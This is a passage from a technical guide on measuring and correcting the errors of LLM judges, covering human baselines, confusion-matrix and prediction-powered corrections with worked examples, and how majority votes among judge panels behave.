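The last judge appears to beat people, 74% to 68%, only because it is compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy than a single person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that judges agreed with the human majority more than people agreed with one another, and warns against reading much into this for the same reason. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) adds a matched human baseline. A simple way to make one is to have four people grade each submission, leave out each person in turn, and compare both that person and the judge with the majority of the other three.

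Low agreement among people can also mean that the grades contain almost no information. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated legal reasoning, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). But most human ratings were a 4 or a 5, and people agreed with each other barely more than chance, so the weak correlations don't show much about the judges. The judges also matched people 96–98% of the time on whether a step of the argument was present, but this doesn't show much either, because the steps were almost always present.

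When several categories are defensible, using a single "correct" label can count reasonable choices as errors. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to mark every category they find reasonable, which they call a *response set*. For example, suppose ten people label the password answer using the original loose descriptions. Three accept only B, two accept only C, and five accept both. If everyone has to choose one category, and three of the five who accept both choose B, the vote is six to four for B.

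| Judge's choice | Matches the majority label? | People who find it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0% |
| B | Yes | 80% |
| C | No | 70% |

The majority label treats A and C as equally wrong, although most people would accept a C and nobody would accept an A. This can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of Guerdan and colleagues' study, extended their test to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

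Response sets take people longer, so they aren't worthwhile for every scorer. A developer can first have two people grade 30 submissions and discuss the ones they disagree on. If one of them missed something, they can correct the grade. If they read the description differently, the developer should decide which reading is right and rewrite the description. If disagreements remain after that, the developer can use response sets for them.

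### Validating one scorer

The meta-eval in OpenAI's original Evals framework had a good basic design, comparing the judge's choices with human labels. The guide that Spice AI hosts calls the result a "metascore". Because this score is percent agreement, the judge that found only half of the C's would still get 0.90. The developer should keep the human labels and check agreement for each category separately.

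Suppose a person and the judge grade 200 submissions for the password chatbot:

| Person's category | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: C | Judge matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 submissions) | 92 | 7 | 1 | 92% |
| B (60 submissions) | 24 | 33 | 3 | 55% |
| C (40 submissions) | 2 | 6 | 32 | 80% |

Many developers would accept the overall agreement of 78.5% and kappa of 0.64, but the judge gives an A to 24 of the 60 submissions that the person graded B. With the usual choice scores, the judge's mean is 0.705 and the person's is 0.65. The developer should read those 24 submissions and then clarify the boundary between A and B.

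After rewriting the prompt, the developer needs new submissions to test the judge on, because the old ones influenced the prompt. Submissions used as examples in the prompt can't be used for testing either. When labels are scarce, a partial remedy is to test only on items that didn't influence the latest revision. *MA-Bench* recalculated kappa on the 137 items that its last rubric revision hadn't affected, and got 0.51.

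The number of human labels in the smallest category limits how precisely the test can measure agreement. If the judge matches 33 of 60 items that humans labeled B, the 95% interval for its true match rate is about 42–67%. If it matches 5 of 10, the interval is 24–76%, which is almost useless.

When C's are rare, the developer can have people grade extra submissions that the judge marked C, but must weight the results. Suppose the judge marks 900 submissions A and 100 C, and people check 100 of the A's and all 100 C's. They find six C's among the A's and confirm 50 of the judge's C's. Six in 100 A's means about 54 in all 900, so the judge found about 50 of 104 C's, or 48%. Without weighting, the result would be 50 of 56, or 89%.

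A scorer with several criteria needs a separate check for each one. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests replies to users with signs of psychosis, three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

The developer should repeat the check whenever the judge model changes, even within the same family. The human labels can be reused, so this takes only a few calls. Sunkavalli calculated how many essays both versions of a model must score to reveal a change. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five score shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100. An A/B/C scorer will often need more, because a small shift in severity leaves most of the letters unchanged.

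A new version of the chatbot can also make an old validation obsolete, because the judge may never have graded answers like the new ones. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the researchers labelled new samples before they used their existing judge to grade five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They chose the main sample before any of the judge's grades were available, so the grades couldn't influence which responses they checked.

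## Correcting and combining judge scores

A developer can also use the human grades that validate a judge to correct its scores. These grades show how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, so the developer can estimate the score people would have given the whole dataset, even if they graded only part of it. The correction applies to the dataset's overall score and can't identify which individual grades are wrong.

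### Two categories

Two numbers describe the errors of a pass-or-fail judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of good submissions that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad ones that it fails. The judge's pass rate is then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

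Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. In the paper's main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If that judge passes 66% of submissions, the true pass rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60.

This judge's pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. A true gap of 10 points between two chatbots shrinks to 6 in the judge's results.

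### Three categories

With more categories, the confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. Suppose human grades show that a judge behaves like this:

| Person's category | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The observed category shares equal the true shares multiplied by this matrix. If a, b and c are the true shares, the judge reports

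- A: 0.9a + 0.3b
- B: 0.1a + 0.6b + 0.2c
- C: 0.1b + 0.8c

Two chatbots, V and W, then score as follows with A = 1, B = 0.5 and C = 0:

| Chatbot | True shares (A, B, C) | True mean | Judge's shares (A, B, C) | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 | 0.675 |
| W | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27, 0.30, 0.43 | 0.42 |

The judge is too generous to both chatbots, but more so to W, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.255.

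To recover V's true shares, the developer solves the equations backwards. The equation for A gives a = 0.6 − b/3, and the equation for C gives c = 0.2375 − 0.125b. The shares add up to 1, so b = 0.3, a = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Software does the same by inverting the matrix. For this judge, the result is equivalent to a new table of choice scores:

corrected mean = 1.077 × (share of A) + 0.308 × (share of B) − 0.077 × (share of C)

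It returns 0.65 for V and 0.35 for W. These numbers make sense only for a dataset's mean, since no single answer has a value of −0.077.

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every system it grades. Suppose W's bad answers are unusually fluent, and the judge gives a B to 40% of them instead of 20%. The correction then returns 0.39 for W, which is still too high.

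Lee and colleagues tested the matrix version on simulated reviews with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 human labels. The judge avoided extreme grades, so it reported about 312 "weak accepts" when there were 250. The correction brought this down to about 265, but the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8. A six-category matrix has 30 free numbers to estimate, so rare categories need extra labels or must be merged with others.

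### Noise and the confidence interval

Chance affects a corrected score twice, through the submissions that the judge grades and through those that people label. Lee and colleagues include both in the variance for two categories:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n judged submissions, t is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity, and q₀ is the specificity. People have labelled m₁ submissions as good and m₀ as bad.

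In the example with a corrected rate of 0.60, 1,000 judged submissions and 100 human labels of each kind give a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. Having the judge grade a million more would narrow the interval only to about 0.52 to 0.68, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. If people instead graded 200 random submissions and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower still, at 0.53 to 0.67.

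The denominator is the square of *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that ignores the text. The correction divides any error in the observed rate by J, so an error of 3 points becomes 5 points when J is 0.6 and 30 points when J is 0.1. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to reach about 85% on both before this correction can beat human labels alone at any true rate. At 90%, the correction beats them when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

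In simulations with 200 human labels, intervals from raw judge scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate similar models. None of the seven judges tested there would have improved on using human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini did.

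The formula can return impossible values when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports a similar-looking failure that probably has another cause. Of its 35 corrected values, 30 exceeded 1, and 28 of those had intervals entirely above 1. The study used the judge's accuracy in the formula where the share of positive verdicts belongs. This gives 1 + (accuracy − sensitivity) / J, which exceeds 1 whenever accuracy is above sensitivity, regardless of the number of labels.

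### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the confusion matrix. People grade a random sample of the dataset, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its mean on the rest:

corrected mean = judge's mean on the rest − (judge's mean on the sample − people's mean on the sample)

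This correction works directly on choice scores, with any number of categories. In the validation table for the password chatbot, the judge averaged 0.705 and the person 0.65 on the same 200 submissions, a difference of 0.055. Suppose those 200 were a random draw from 2,000, and the judge averages 0.72 on the other 1,800. The corrected mean is 0.72 − 0.055 = 0.665.

A refinement called PPI++ also chooses how much weight to give the judge:

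corrected mean = people's mean on the sample + w × (judge's mean on the rest − judge's mean on the sample)

With w = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The software picks the w that gives the smallest variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0 and does little harm. For the password chatbot, the approximate 95% margins are:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | ±0.054 |
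| Confusion matrix | ±0.053 |
| PPI | ±0.039 |
| PPI++ | ±0.036 |

Correcting with the matrix gives almost no improvement over using the human grades alone, partly because this method uses those grades only to estimate error rates and ignores how many A's, B's and C's people gave. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two categories and in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity formula unless the judge is perfect.

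They also tested the methods on users' choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the cases. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27–0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35–0.44 with PPI and 0.76–0.96 with the older formula, but a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.23–0.26 wide. The judges' accuracy was close to chance on some of these comparisons, so even the best correction did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

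Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for estimating the benefit in advance:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of submissions, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. In the password example ρ² is 0.63, so 200 human labels are worth about 465. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth roughly one and a half, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Each system should have at least 30 human labels and must have at least 15.

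PPI assumes that the labelled submissions are a random sample of the dataset. If people graded extra C's, the developer has to weight them. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula stays unbiased even when the labelled set has a different share of good answers from the dataset, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer can therefore reuse old labels with the confusion matrix, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the old ones.

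### Comparing two systems

Reusing one set of error rates for several systems reduces the number of labels needed, but it can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 0.048. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

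| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Shared error rates | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Separate error rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++ | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

The correction with shared error rates made a wrong conclusion worse. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Sharing the error rates adds a bias that grows with 1/J. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but it overstated the lead, and one of the two intervals barely included the true value.

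Checking whether J differs between systems is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that shared error rates are safe to use. On mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were practically tied. Correcting with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead with both judges, while PPI++ correctly found no clear difference. A developer comparing chatbots should therefore have people grade every chatbot's answers to a random set of questions, and correct each chatbot's scores separately.

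Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems and counted how often a test on raw judge scores found a significant difference. For graded scales, false positives peaked when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small, consistent bias toward one system looks significant when the judge makes little random error. In one scenario with two categories, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. These rates depend on how much bias the simulation assumes, and developers can't know how biased their own judge is without human labels for outputs from each system.

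### Majority vote or mean

Developers also try to reduce errors by using several judges. Unlike repeated runs of one judge, a panel of different models can balance out each model's biases. Suppose A scores 1, C scores 0, and three judges grade a submission A, A and C. A majority vote gives A, for a score of 1, while the mean is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.667. With a pass threshold of 0.7, the submission passes by vote but fails by mean.

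One outlying judge can't change a majority vote, but the mean reflects disagreement among the judges, so it is better for ranking submissions. Pooling the judges' label probabilities, as JudgeMoE does, keeps even more information. The example panel grader in Microsoft's *Grader* documentation averages scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80 to get 0.73, and it also offers a majority option.

Inspect uses a strict majority by default. According to UK AISI, a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. A judge whose reply is unreadable still counts as part of the panel, so if this happens to one of three judges, the other two must agree. With two judges, any disagreement leaves the submission without a majority.

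Inspect then leaves the submission unscored and excludes it from the mean. Suppose three judges agree that 70 answers are correct and 20 are incorrect, but each choose a different grade (correct, partial or incorrect) for the other ten. Inspect reports 70 / 90 = 0.778, while averaging the judges' scores gives (70 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.75. The excluded answers are the hardest to grade, so the developer should report how many there are.

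The setting "mode" restores Inspect's earlier rule, under which the most common grade wins even without a majority. UK AISI says the order in which the developer listed the judges breaks ties. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* still uses "mode" in its example panel, so anyone who copies the example gets the older rule. The same page describes "collect", which keeps every judge's verdict so the developer can compare rules later.

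MLflow, an open-source platform for machine-learning projects, breaks ties in a vote among judges alphabetically, so a tie between A and C becomes an A, and a tie between "pass" and "fail" becomes a fail. The vote also stops with an error if any judge returns nothing.

### How many independent votes a panel has

A majority vote is most useful when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If they all fail on the same submissions, it is right 80% of the time, and the two extra judges add only cost. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is r:

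effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation r for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. By the same formula, three such judges are worth 1.68 votes and five are worth 1.95, and adding more can never raise the total above 2.6.

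| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent panels, even with access to the correct answers.

Some of this correlation comes from the datasets. The correct label was the majority answer among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. Judges that all choose the same reasonable minority reading count as making the same error. But human raters reached 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, so disputed labels don't explain all of the correlation.

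The comparison with the best judge also puts the panel at a disadvantage, because Kohli used the same answers to identify that judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a weak judge when a developer has no human labels and can't tell which judge is best. When labels are available, picking the best judge is cheaper and often more accurate.

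Larger and newer panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the same three datasets. Choosing which judges to include helped more than adding judges. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced up to two with judges that ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points in all eight tests. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

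*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that taking the median grade of several stronger judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not clearly better on any dataset than using the most accurate judge alone. The paper also examined 83 cases in which a cheaper kind of model had confidently disagreed with the human label. The median of three LLM judges agreed with that model in 82 of them. Some of the human labels may therefore be wrong, so such cases are worth having a person recheck.

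Unanimous verdicts are still more reliable than others. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 72.0% overall. As with repeated runs of one judge, people should check split verdicts first and then a sample of the unanimous ones.

PPI can use a panel's score just as it uses a single judge's. The human sample measures the panel's average error, including mistakes that all its members share, so the correction doesn't require the judges to be independent. A second judge is worth paying for if it raises ρ² enough to save more in human labels than it costs to run.
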